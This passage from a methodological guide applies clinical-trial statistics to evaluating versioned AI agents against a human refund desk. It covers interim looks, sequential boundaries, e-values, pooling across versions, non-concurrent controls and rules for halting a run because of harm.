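In the earlier example of detecting a rise from 75% to 80%, testing at the 10% level instead of 2.5% cuts the tasks needed in each group from about 1,090 to about 620. If the run had stood at z = 0, however, the team would have had to test at 0.3%, which needs far more tasks than a test at 2.5%, so it would have been better off starting again.

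The method does not protect against several other problems:

- If the agent changes at the halfway point, a significant result again shows only that at least one version beats the desk. To claim that version 2 does, the team still needs a p-value below 0.025 from version 2's own tasks.
- It controls false positives, but it does not remove bias from the estimated size of the effect.
- It cannot repair an unfair comparison. If the desk stops receiving random requests in the second half, or a new rater scores only the agent, the p-value from that half is wrong at any level.
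- It needs an original design. A team that never fixed a sample size or a final test has no conditional rejection probability to calculate.

Kunzmann and colleagues argue that researchers should use the method sparingly, even though it controls the error rate. They consider an unplanned redesign reasonable after new evidence from outside the trial, an operational problem or a change in the trial's objective, but not in response to interim results. A team that expects to adjust the design to interim results can plan a two-stage design from the start, which will be more efficient. By this standard, a team can justify redesigning an agent's run because a model was withdrawn, but not because the first half of the results was disappointing.

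Good records sometimes make the method unnecessary. Kunz and colleagues describe a British trial of shoulder surgery whose main outcome required a hospital visit, which became difficult during the pandemic. Before seeing any interim data, the researchers switched to a questionnaire that patients could answer by post or phone. They already had questionnaire scores for every patient who had finished, so they could use one outcome for the whole trial. An agent team can do the same if it logs a second measure of success from the first task.

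### Letting versions borrow from each other

Evaluators often need an estimate for a new version that has handled very few tasks. Ignoring the earlier versions wastes information, but pooling everything treats the versions as identical. Partial pooling is a compromise, which statisticians usually carry out with a hierarchical model. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls*, use one to link a control group's results from different periods. For agent versions, the same model would be:

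True success rate of version v = overall average + deviation of version v

The deviations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. (This τ is unrelated to the share of data in the earlier formulas.) A small τ means that the versions are nearly alike, so the model relies heavily on the old ones. If the overall average is already well known, the estimate for a new version is:

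Estimate = k × its own success rate + (1 − k) × overall average, where k = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the new version's own rate. Suppose that the earlier versions averaged 74% and a new one succeeds on 66 of its first 100 tasks, which gives an SE of 4.7 points. The estimate then depends on how similar the team assumes the versions to be:

| Assumed spread between versions (τ) | Weight on the new version's own data | Estimate | 95% interval |
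|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4% | 73.7% | 71.7% to 75.6% |
| 5 points | 53% | 69.8% | 63.0% to 76.5% |
| 20 points | 95% | 66.4% | 57.4% to 75.5% |

If the company requires a 70% success rate, the new version passes comfortably under the first assumption and falls just short under the second. The first interval is narrow almost entirely because of the assumption that the new version resembles the old ones, which the evaluation should be testing.

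A full hierarchical model estimates τ from the data, but three or four versions provide little information about how much versions vary. The result then depends on the prior distribution, the range of values the team considers plausible before seeing the data. Kunz and colleagues advise making this range cover small to large differences when there is no relevant outside evidence, and varying it to see whether the conclusion changes. An agent team may have such evidence from its past acceptance tests. If earlier upgrades typically moved the score on fixed tasks by five points, assuming a spread of one point would be hard to defend.

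The model also assumes that nobody has reason, before seeing the results, to expect one version to do better than another. That is doubtful for agents, because developers intend upgrades to be improvements. The model will pull an upgrade's score towards its predecessors' scores, understating any improvement or decline. The assumption is more plausible for a series of small prompt edits than for a change of underlying model, so a team could share information only between versions that use the same underlying model.

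Bofill Roig and colleagues describe a safeguard against old data that conflict with the new. The prior is a mixture of two distributions, a confident one based on the earlier results and a vague one that largely ignores them. The researchers choose the vague part's starting weight based on how sceptical they are about borrowing from the earlier results, and that weight then changes with the data.

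Suppose the refund team gives the vague part a weight of 20% and a spread of 20 points, and the confident part a spread of 5 points. If the new version succeeded on only 46 of 100 tasks, the vague part's weight would rise to 99%, and the model would almost stop borrowing. If it succeeded on 66, that weight would fall to 13%. The safeguard therefore works when the success rate collapses, but after an eight-point drop on 100 tasks, the model would keep borrowing from the old versions.

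A simpler approach is to discount the old data, counting each old task as a fraction *a* of a new one:

Estimate = (*a* × old successes + new successes) / (*a* × old tasks + new tasks)

With 740 successes in 1,000 old tasks and 66 in 100 new ones, the estimated success rate is 66.0% at *a* = 0, 70.0% at *a* = 0.1, 72.7% at *a* = 0.5 and 73.3% at *a* = 1. Even at *a* = 0.1, the old tasks count as much as the new ones because there are ten times as many. Evaluators should therefore consider the discounted number of old tasks as well as *a*.

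The fraction can also depend on age. Burgon and colleagues multiply a dataset's weight by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, for each further update since it was current. With four earlier datasets, the latest gets about 46% of the weight and the oldest about 10%. They run the new model on the old datasets, so they discount old tasks rather than an old model's results. This is a safer use of old data because every score belongs to the version under evaluation. An agent team can do the same by running the new version on stored requests.

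Statisticians disagree about how much bias to accept in return for a more precise estimate. Under the FDA's draft, a trial's main estimate should generally have little or no bias. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, argue in effect that with small samples, the gain in precision can outweigh the bias. When someone has to approve a version of an agent, the separate estimate for that version should be the main result. A partially pooled estimate is more useful for provisional decisions, such as whether to send a new version more traffic, and the team should report it under at least two assumed spreads.

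### Versions that never overlapped

When an abrupt switch leaves no period with both versions at work, an evaluator can still compare them through a constant reference such as the human desk, as in a tracker trial:

Effect of the upgrade = (version 2 − desk, in November) − (version 1 − desk, in October)

Suppose the desk received 1,000 random requests each month and settled 82% correctly in October and 67% in November. With the agent's overall scores, the effect is (62.6 − 67.0) − (74.0 − 82.0) = 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.9 to 9.1. This interval is roughly 1.4 times as wide as one from a direct comparison with groups of the same size, because it includes the uncertainty of four success rates instead of two.

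The calculation assumes that the change from October to November affected the agent and the desk equally, but the result depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or in odds. The desk's success rate fell by 15 points. If version 1's rate had fallen by the same amount, it would have been 59.0% in November, and the upgrade would have added 3.6 points. The desk's odds of success fell by 55%. If version 1's odds had fallen by the same proportion, its success rate would have been 55.9%, and the upgrade would have added 6.7 points. The earlier calculation from easy and hard tasks gave 58.0%, between the two. The protocol should state which scale the team will use.

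Researchers have examined this assumption closely in platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group and let treatments join and leave. For a treatment that joins late, the patients who entered the control group before then are "non-concurrent controls". Including them enlarges the sample but biases the comparison if outcomes have changed over time. In the refund example, averaging the desk's two months gives 74.5%, so version 2 would appear to trail the desk by 11.9 points. In November, when both were handling requests, version 2 trailed by 4.4 points.

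The 2021 paper by Bofill Roig and colleagues analyses a way to adjust for this. It uses another treatment, present in both periods, to measure how outcomes changed:

Adjusted control = (1 − ρ) × later control + ρ × [earlier control + (later result of treatment 1 − earlier result of treatment 1)]

Suppose version 1 had kept a random share of November's requests and succeeded on 58% of them, a fall of 16 points. The desk's October result then becomes 82 − 16 = 66%. If the desk and version 1 handled equal numbers of requests in both months, ρ is 0.25, and the desk's adjusted result is 0.75 × 67 + 0.25 × 66 = 66.75%. Its variance is 25% lower than that of November's result alone. This reduction cannot exceed 50% while the desk and version 1 receive equal numbers of requests each month.

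After an abrupt switch there is no such bridge, so the desk's October results don't help compare version 2 with the desk. That is another reason to keep the old version running for an overlap period, even on a small share of the tasks.

Bofill Roig and colleagues simulated each scenario 100,000 times. When outcomes changed equally in every group, the adjustment held the Type I error rate at its 2.5% target, whether the change was sudden, steady or a rise followed by a fall. When the control group improved by more than treatment 1 did, the error rate could exceed 5%. With pass-or-fail outcomes and a treatment 1 that was worse than the control, it could exceed 10%. Giving treatment 1 its own time trend in the model removed the problem, but then the earlier controls no longer contributed to the estimate.

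Agents' scores could easily follow different trends. If fraudsters find a phrase that makes version 1 pay false claims, its score will fall while the desk's stays the same. The adjustment would then wrongly lower the desk's October result and make version 2 look better than it is.

Another approach, the Bayesian Time Machine, divides a trial into equal time intervals and estimates a separate time effect for each. It assumes that each change between intervals will be similar to the one before, so it suits a gradual shift among customers better than a billing error that doubles the number of disputes overnight. It too assumes that time affects every group equally. Bofill Roig and colleagues adapted the method to continuous outcomes in a 2024 paper.

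Interim decisions make it harder to combine results across versions. Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig (2025), in *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, found that an interim analysis of the first treatment adds bias to the estimate for the second. They propose an estimator that substantially reduces the bias and the inflated error rate, and still has more power than an analysis of concurrent controls alone. A team that retires version 1 after a bad interim result creates a similar problem, because it uses version 1's results to measure how conditions changed.

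Regulators have given little specific advice on platform trials. The 2022 review *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* found that only 4 of 37 guidance documents focused on these trials, and 30 of the 37 raised concerns that earlier and later controls might not be comparable. For agents, the concurrent comparison should be the main result, with the adjusted comparison as a supplement.

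### Matching the method to the estimand

| Estimand | Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen version | That version's tasks alone, standardised if the buyer's task mix differs | Success rates within each task type will stay the same |
| One frozen version with very few tasks | Partial pooling or discounting, as a supplement | The versions are about as similar as the team says |
| The service as its operators maintain it | All tasks, weighted as they arrived | Nothing about the versions' similarity, but future maintenance has to resemble past maintenance |
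| Whether the maintained service ever beat a comparator | Combination test, or the conditional rejection probability after an unplanned change | Fair concurrent comparisons throughout, and weights or an original design fixed in advance |
| The effect of a particular change, with an overlap period | Difference within each week, then averaged over the weeks | Random assignment |
| The effect of a particular change, without overlap | Comparison through a constant reference | Time affected the versions and the reference equally |
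| A design principle | Partial pooling of the effect measured under each version | The effects vary around a common average |

When evaluating a design principle, the evaluator should pool its effects rather than the success rates. If checking the refund policy adds 6 points with one language model, 2 with another and 7 with a third, the hierarchical model estimates both the average gain and how much it varies. A reader who plans to use a fourth language model needs both estimates.

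A statistical test of whether the versions are similar enough to combine will often miss real differences between them. Suppose that version 1's true lead over the desk is 6 points and version 2's is 1, and the team measures each lead with a standard error of 2.5 points. A two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference between the leads only about 29% of the time. Kunz and colleagues recommend against relying on a formal test for trials that the pandemic disrupted, and Lösch and Neuhäuser would use one only for exploration. Koch argues that the sponsor should have to justify combining the stages of a trial, rather than regulators having to prove that the stages differ.

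Koch illustrates the difficulty with a bipolar disorder trial that he divides into three parts. One group's average change on the rating scale stayed at about 13 points in all three. The other group's shrank from 11.5 points to 10.0 and then 8.5, so the gap between the groups more than doubled. Koch asks what people would have thought if this pattern had appeared after a design change at an interim analysis. A team whose agent's lead grows after an upgrade should likewise check whether the agent improved or the comparator got worse.

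The team should not combine results if success meant different things before and after the change and nobody can rescore the earlier tasks, as in Koch's imagined drug trial. It also should not combine them if the agent has been given a different job. Kunz and colleagues describe a French trial of hydrocortisone for severe pneumonia that began to receive patients with COVID-19 because its rules did not exclude them. The researchers paused the original trial and set up a separate study within it for the COVID-19 patients. If a refund agent starts to handle fraud investigations, the team should likewise evaluate that work separately.

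Versions whose results point in opposite directions should also be reported separately if the reader has to choose between them. If version 1 of an agent beats the desk by 8 points and version 2 loses to it by 6, the average over equal numbers of tasks is a 1-point lead. A company that approved version 2 based on that average would be replacing its staff with an agent that performs worse.

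## Stopping early when the question is answered

A comparison between the refund agent and the human desk may answer the question weeks before the last planned task. Continuing after that costs money and gives half the customers the worse service. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) describes this waste in poker matches between language-model agents, where each hand costs $0.07 to $0.30 in model fees. The designers fixed the number of hands in advance, so they paid for all of them no matter how early one side's lead became decisive.

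A team can stop early only if it inspects the results before the run ends. Each of these interim looks gives chance another opportunity to produce a false finding. Suppose the company assigns 2,180 requests at random, half to the agent and half to the desk, which is enough to detect a success rate of 80% against 75%. It tests the difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the requests and stops at the first significant result. If the agent and the desk are equally good, the chance of a false finding is 14.2%. The lecture notes in the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023) give the rates for other numbers of looks:

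| Tests at the 5% level | False findings if each test uses all the data so far | False findings if each test uses only new data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

The middle column is lower because successive tests share most of their data, so they tend to agree. The last column applies to a team that throws away its results and starts again.

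Statisticians have known for half a century that repeated looks at the data raise the error rate. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that a significance threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall error rate at 5%. He also advised researchers to state the number and timing of the looks in the protocol.

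Watching a live dashboard with a p-value or an ordinary confidence interval amounts to testing continuously. If the run never ended, the p-value would almost certainly fall below 5% at some point, even with no real difference. If the team would have stopped on any day when the dashboard showed a clear winner, the problem remains even if nobody planned a test for a particular day. Stopping because the money ran out or the provider withdrew the model doesn't inflate the false positive rate, as long as the results played no part in the decision.

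### Boundaries for planned looks

A group sequential design fixes the number and timing of looks at the data in advance and requires stronger evidence at each look than a single test would, so that the error rate over the whole run stays at 5%. Pocock's version (1977) uses the same threshold at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's (1979) starts with a very high threshold and lowers it at each later look. The table below gives the z-scores for five equally spaced looks, and its last two columns convert them into the smallest lead over the desk that would stop the refund run.

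| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Lead needed, Pocock | Lead needed, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.562 | 9.6 points | 18.2 points |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.226 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.634 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.281 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.040 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Pocock's boundary stops a trial sooner than O'Brien and Fleming's when the effect is real, but it needs a larger maximum sample. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* compares the two for three looks and 90% power. With Pocock's boundary, the largest possible trial is 15% bigger than one with no interim looks, and the average trial is 28% smaller if the treatment works as expected. With O'Brien and Fleming's, the largest trial is under 2% bigger and the average one is 20% smaller.

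Pocock later recommended against his own procedure. Under it, a run can finish with a z-score of 2.3, which would have been significant without interim looks, and still count as a failure. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary sets high early thresholds, which also suit the start of a study, when staff may not yet understand the protocol. Agent runs have similar early problems, such as logging faults and raters who are new to the checklist, so this boundary is usually the better choice.

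Outcomes also keep arriving for 14 days after a run stops, while customers can still reopen their refunds. In its draft guideline on adaptive designs, the FDA asks sponsors to report both the interim analysis that triggered the stop and the analysis of all the data.

### Looks at unplanned times

Looks rarely fall exactly where the protocol put them. Lan and DeMets solved this in 1983 by fixing how much of the error rate a study may use up by any point, instead of fixing the thresholds. For a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, the most popular rule is:

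Error spent by fraction *t* of the planned data = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414 / √*t*)]

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Suppose the refund team first checks the results after 632 requests, or 29% of the planned total. The formula allows a cumulative false-positive probability of 0.003% by then, which gives a threshold of 4.00. At a second check after 1,199 requests (55%), the cumulative probability may reach 0.25%, and the threshold is 2.81. The final threshold is 1.97, barely above the 1.96 of a test with no interim checks.

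The team can move a look because of a holiday or because a provider has announced a model's retirement date. It should not add one because the latest scores are promising, since the calculation assumes that the timing does not depend on the results.

### Stopping because success is out of reach

A team can also stop a run for futility, when it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues. The team can judge this by calculating the chance of a significant final result, assuming the effect is as large as they originally hoped. If the refund agent is slightly behind the desk halfway through, with a z-score of −0.5, that chance has fallen from 80% to about 10%.

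The FDA's draft recommends non-binding futility rules, which the people monitoring the trial may override without raising the Type I error rate. A binding rule allows slightly lower thresholds for success, but the error rate is no longer controlled if anyone ignores it. Agent teams should prefer non-binding rules, because a company may have good reasons to continue, such as wanting to know how the agent handles a rare type of request. They need separate rules for stopping because of harm.

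### Why early stopping exaggerates effects

A run that stops early for success has, by definition, just had unusually good results, and the table of boundaries shows how strong this selection is. Pocock's boundary allows a stop at the first look only if the observed lead is at least 9.6 points, even when the agent's true lead is 5.

*Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials with up to ten looks at the data and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The estimated effect averaged 0.53 in trials that reached significance and 0.23 in the rest. The average across all trials was 0.45, so even someone who read every trial would have overestimated the effect. Methods for correcting the estimate exist, but according to the chapter, researchers rarely use them.

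Stopping early also leaves less evidence about other questions. In two weeks, for example, the agent may not have handled any month-end billing requests. A company that needs to know the size of the gain, or how it varies between types of request, may do better to run the evaluation to the end.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Newer methods let a team check the results at any time, as often as it likes. They are easiest to understand as bets. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the refund agent succeeds on at most 70% of requests, and the team hopes the true rate is 80%. A bettor starts with $1 and stakes part of the money on each request before the outcome is known. Each success multiplies the money by 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14. Each failure multiplies it by 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67.

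If the true rate is exactly 70%, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 1.14 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the bettor loses on average.

| Results so far | Money |
|---|---|
| 2 successes | $1.31 |
| 2 successes, 1 failure | $0.87 |
| 70 successes in 100 | $0.06 |
| 80 successes in 100 | $13.11 |
| 120 successes in 150 | $47.45 |

The money is an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A bettor who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40. If more than 1 in 40 bettors reached $40 and stopped there, the average across all bettors would exceed the $1 each started with. A team can therefore check the money after every request, declare that the rate exceeds 70% as soon as the money reaches $40, and still keep the Type I error rate at or below 2.5%. Jean Ville proved the general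 result in 1939.

For a randomised comparison, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) pairs one outcome from each group. The bettor's money grows by a fraction λ if only the new treatment succeeds, shrinks by λ if only the control does, and otherwise stays the same. The bettor may change λ between pairs, using only earlier results.

The bets have to be on independent outcomes, or each bet has to be fair given everything before it. If one customer makes ten similar requests, ten separate bets would count nearly the same evidence ten times. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read financial charts, handles this by betting once on the average of each independent episode. The refund team could bet once per customer.

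A confidence sequence comes from placing such bets against every possible success rate at once. At any moment, the interval contains the rates against which no bettor has yet reached the threshold. With 95% probability, the true rate is inside the interval at every look, so the team can stop whenever it likes. A common version for large samples has:

Half-width = (*s* / √*n*) × √[(1 + 1/*x*) × ln((1 + *x*) / 0.05²)]

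Here *s* is the standard deviation of the outcomes and *n* is the number of tasks. Setting *x* = *n*/120 makes the interval most efficient at about 1,000 tasks. With 740 successes in 1,000 tasks, this interval runs from 69.8% to 78.2%, compared with 71.3% to 76.7% for an ordinary interval.

### The price of stopping at any time

At its most efficient point, the confidence sequence is about 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary interval, so matching the ordinary interval's width takes 2.4 times as many tasks. A yes-or-no test needs a smaller increase in sample size. In the comparison of 80% with 75%, betting on 1,090 pairs of requests would detect the agent's lead about 65% of the time, compared with 80% for a single test at the end. Raising the detection rate to 80% would take up to about 1,500 pairs, although many runs would stop well before that.

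Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial with success rates of 45% and 30%, up to 200 patients per group and a 2.5% limit on false positives. With five looks at the data, e-values detected the difference 69% of the time and an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary detected it 87% of the time. With 20 looks, the figures were 72% and 86%. Unadjusted tests at 20 looks detected the difference 93% of the time, but they also found an effect in 14.8% of trials where there was none.

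Power depends heavily on the size of the bet, λ. In the same trial, the best λ was 0.31. With λ = 0.10 the money grew too slowly and power fell to 12%, and with λ = 0.50 the money swung so widely that power fell to 59%. E-values do worse on small differences, which agent teams will often be looking for. When the true difference was 10 points instead of 15, e-values had 29% power with 20 looks, compared with 53% for the group sequential boundary.

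Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, explain why ordinary e-value tests lose power. They prove that e-value tests and adaptive designs are formally equivalent, since an adaptive design is a bet that ends with either exactly $40 or nothing. In the earlier example of redesigning a run halfway through, the team had a 10% conditional rejection probability. Dividing that by the 2.5% error rate gives an e-value of 4, so the team had turned $1 into $4 and needed a further tenfold gain to reach the $40 threshold. Ordinary e-value tests often end with amounts such as $13, which does not count as a finding, or $113, which is $73 more than necessary.

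Leftover money is useful if someone wants to continue later, because betting can resume at $13 with a new batch of data. If the maximum sample is fixed, the leftover money is wasted. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (Baas, 2026) therefore calculates bets from the money and number of patients remaining, to get the most power out of a small trial.

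A team that can keep to a few scheduled looks at the data should use a group sequential boundary. E-values are worth their drawbacks when managers will watch a dashboard anyway, or when nobody can predict how long the run will last.

### What a version change does to each method

A group sequential boundary assumes that the run measures the same effect throughout. If the agent changes, the boundary still limits false findings when no version differs from the desk, as long as requests are still assigned at random. But a finding may reflect an old version's results more than the current one's.

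Suppose version 1 does well and the z-score at the second of five looks is 2.8, just short of O'Brien and Fleming's boundary of 3.226. The company then upgrades to version 2, which is no better than the desk. The accumulated test still has about a 50% chance of crossing the boundary at one of the remaining three looks, because most of the evidence needed to cross it came from version 1. A poor first version can also keep the test from detecting a good second one.

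E-values from successive versions can be multiplied together. If the bettor turns $1 into $13 on version 1 and carries the $13 over to version 2, they only have to just over triple it to reach $40. Sokolova and Sokolov point out that the product is valid only if each part tests the same claim. For the refund agent, the null hypothesis is that no version succeeds on more than 70% of requests, so reaching $40 shows only that at least one version does. To support a claim about version 2 alone, the bettor has to start again with $1.

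Unlike the combination tests described earlier, multiplying e-values lets the team use the results to decide when to switch versions. An e-value remains valid even if the team replaces version 1 because of a good or bad week. But if both versions attempt copies of the same tasks, their results are related, and the team should average the e-values instead of multiplying them.

A widely used confidence sequence by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas requires a constant success rate, according to *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025), which presents an alternative that allows the rate to drift. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) presents a similar extension for large-sample confidence sequences. When the rate changes, both alternatives cover the average rate so far.

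The agent scored 74.0% in October and 62.6% in November, and the interval after 2,000 tasks runs from 65.1% to 71.5%. This interval is suitable for a report on the maintained service, but it contains neither version's own rate.

A dashboard must not narrow its interval by keeping only the overlap between past intervals. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) explains that this is valid only if the quantity never changes. Here the intervals at the end of each month overlap from 69.8% to 71.5%, a narrow range that excludes both versions' values and the two-month average.

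Balachandran simulated audits in which the assumption fails. When conditions drift, that method's confidence sequence guarantees coverage only of a weighted average. With a 5% error allowance, it missed the plain running average in 6.4% of audits under smooth drift and 15.9% under sudden bursts. Restarting the sequence on a sliding window nearly eliminated the misses under smooth drift but left a 6.5% error rate under bursts.

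To describe version 2 on its own, the best approach is to start a new confidence sequence when it enters the run. After 1,000 tasks this gives 58.0% to 67.2%. If the team learns about a change only later, it can subtract one running total from another, as *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) does for recent error rates:

Highest total for November = highest total for both months − lowest total for October

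The lowest total follows in the same way. The resulting interval for version 2 is 52.0% to 73.2%, more than twice as wide as the one from a new sequence. But the team can use any starting date, even one picked after seeing the scores.

### Continue, restart or split the error budget

When a version changes between looks, the team can choose what to do in this order:

1. If the run describes the maintained service, or asks whether any version beat the desk, continue with the same boundary or the same money. Report each version's results separately as well.
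2. If the claim concerns the new version alone, and the change had nothing to do with the results, restart with a fresh error budget. A provider's withdrawal of the old model would qualify. The old version's data no longer count towards a finding.
3. If the results prompted the change, or the company would announce a success for whichever version achieved one, split a single budget between the versions.
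4. If nobody can establish why the change happened, treat it as a response to the results.

These rules belong in the protocol with the other rules for handling changes. A fresh error budget limits the chance of a false finding for each version separately, so if both versions are tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is almost 10%.

A company that expects no more than five versions can give each one a fifth of the budget. If it cannot predict the number of versions, it can use the same shrinking shares as for acceptance tests. In the betting example, the bets on the first three versions would have to turn $1 into $66, $263 and $592. With a true success rate of 80%, this takes about 163, 217 and 248 tasks on average, compared with 143 for the usual $40.

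Error spending can further reduce the drawback of splitting. If the refund team retires version 1 after its first look, at 29% of the data, it has spent only 0.003 percentage points of its 2.5% error budget. It can close that test for good and give version 2 practically the whole budget. After the second look, at 55%, it would still have 2.25 percentage points left.

Some hosted models change too often for restarts to work. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint that Leshin and colleagues took of the model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct on the host DeepInfra triggered a change alarm, while the same model on its creator's service triggered none. A team that restarted at every alarm would never collect enough data. Instead, the team can continue the run and report the average over the whole period, or move to a steadier host before starting.

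### Restarting after every disappointment

Giving each new prompt a fresh budget raises the risk of a false finding if the team keeps rewriting the prompt until a test succeeds. Suppose the refund agent performs exactly as well as the desk under every prompt. Every two weeks the team tests the latest prompt at the 5% level and, if it finds no difference, rewrites the prompt and starts again with new data. The chance of at least one false finding within ten rounds is 40.1%, about twice as high as from testing the accumulated data ten times without correction. If the team stops only for a result in the agent's favour, the chance is still 22%.

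E-values don't protect against this. A team that loses most of its first dollar and then puts in another has staked $2. After ten versions it has staked $10, so a version that reaches $40 has returned only four times the total stake. A valid claim at the original error rate would require the ten bets together to be worth $400. Alternatively, the team can divide the first dollar into ten stakes of ten cents, which is the same as giving each version a tenth of the error budget.

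Each test in such a series can look faultless on its own. The last one has a dated protocol, a frozen version and a p-value below 5%, and a reader can't tell that nine others came before it. The change log should therefore record every test that was started, including the abandoned ones, and how much of the error budget each used.

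## Halting a run because of harm

Suppose the refund agent starts paying the wrong customers in the third week of a run. The team doesn't know yet whether the agent is better than the human desk, but it can't wait for enough data to find out while customers lose money. It needs a halting rule, a rule set in advance for pausing or ending a run because of harm.

Halting a run because of harm should require less evidence than stopping it early because the question has been answered. The two decisions differ mainly in the consequences of a mistake. A team that stops too soon for success reports a false finding, so the boundaries for early stopping require strong evidence. Halting without good cause loses a few days of data and sends extra work to the desk, but failing to halt lets the harm continue.

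A single severe event may be enough to halt a run, such as the agent showing one customer's bank details to another. Every copy of the agent runs the same configuration, so a request like the one that caused the first failure is likely to cause another. The decision also has to be quick, because an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day and makes harmful errors on 5% of them will make about 1,000 such errors in two days.

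### Who decides in a clinical trial

Many clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, made up of experts who regularly review the results and recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* explains that the committee members are often the only people who see unblinded results while the trial is running. They can therefore compare harm between the treatment groups without revealing the results to the people who run the trial.

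US regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), still a draft in July 2026, is meant to replace guidance from 2006. ICH's draft on adaptive designs allows for a committee departing from the plan because of an unexpected safety problem.

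The 2025 trial of AI Consult at Penda Health used the same arrangement for an AI tool. An independent board could recommend changing the protocol, suspending the trial or ending it. Agweyu and colleagues reported every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours of learning of it, and the board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients. The trial had no formal rule for stopping because of benefit, since clinicians made all treatment decisions.

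Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to the tool. At that rate, the board would have seen only three or four events across both groups at its early review, so it could have noticed only a drastic difference. The paper's abstract describes the AI assistance as safe, but its discussion includes the caveats that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm and that finding no difference does not show equal safety. Detecting a modest difference in hospitalisations or deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

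Near misses are more common than injuries, so they can give an earlier warning. When experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, they judged 4.2% of its outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A team evaluating agents can likewise count the harmful actions that a person or a payment check blocked.

A 48-hour deadline is too slow for most agents. The Penda trial enrolled about 225 patients in two days, while an agent with 10,000 requests a day would handle 20,000 in the same time. Software should therefore pause the agent as soon as a written trigger occurs, and people can decide afterwards what to do. Lonkar recommends that every trial release have an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop it. It would be sensible to let any engineer on duty pause the agent, but only someone outside the team restart it.

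A paused run stays open, unlike a terminated one. During a pause, the desk takes over and the team keeps recording the requests the agent would have received. A report on the maintained service has to include these requests, because customers experienced the pause as part of that service.

### Suspension duties in the EU

Some companies also have a legal duty to halt. Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires a provider testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions to report any serious incident and take immediate measures to mitigate it. A provider that can't take such measures must suspend the test until it can, or end it. The provider must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if it ends the test, and must notify the national authority if it suspends or ends the test.

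Under *Article 76* of the EU AI Act (2024), a market surveillance authority can suspend a test, end it or require changes to it after a serious incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

A team still needs its own halting rule, because Article 60 sets no numerical threshold and a few misdirected refunds would probably not count as a serious incident. The article also lets a provider mitigate first and suspend only if that fails. With an agent, the mitigation is often an untested patch. It is safer to pause the agent, test the patch and then resume, unless the team can remove the danger by withdrawing a permission.

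A July 2026 EU amendment extended Article 60 to AI in more kinds of regulated product. It also let member states authorise tests of AI in other products, such as machinery, under the same suspension duties. The amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but not Article 60, which therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in the EU AI Act's *Article 113* (2024). The rules for classifying a system as high-risk were also postponed, so it is unclear how authorities will enforce the suspension duties before those rules apply.

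### Counting harmful errors

Suppose the company can tolerate harmful errors on 1% of tasks, and its protocol halts the run at the fourth such error within 100 tasks. If the errors are independent and the true rate is *p*, then:

Chance of a halt = 1 − (chance of 0, 1, 2 or 3 errors in 100 tasks)

Chance of exactly *k* errors = C(100, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from 100. The rule falsely halts 1.8% of runs when the true rate is 1%, and it halts 74% of runs when the true rate is 5%. The team can check the count after every task without raising the false-halt rate, because the count never goes down and the 1.8% already covers all 100 tasks.

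A longer run needs a stricter threshold. An eight-week run of 2,000 tasks contains 20 blocks of 100. If the true rate is 1% and the count restarts with each block, the chance of at least one false halt is 31%. Halting at the fifth error reduces this to 7%, but a 5% rate then triggers a halt within the first 100 tasks only 56% of the time, and within the first 200 tasks 81% of the time. The team can avoid fixed blocks by using e-values to test the hypothesis that the rate is at most 1%.

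The rule also depends on someone finding the errors. If reviewers check only half of the tasks, a true rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the chance of a halt at the fourth error falls from 74% to 24%. The harm count should use signals that arrive quickly, such as a payment to an account that doesn't match the order, because waiting 14 days to see whether a customer complains would make the rule nearly useless.

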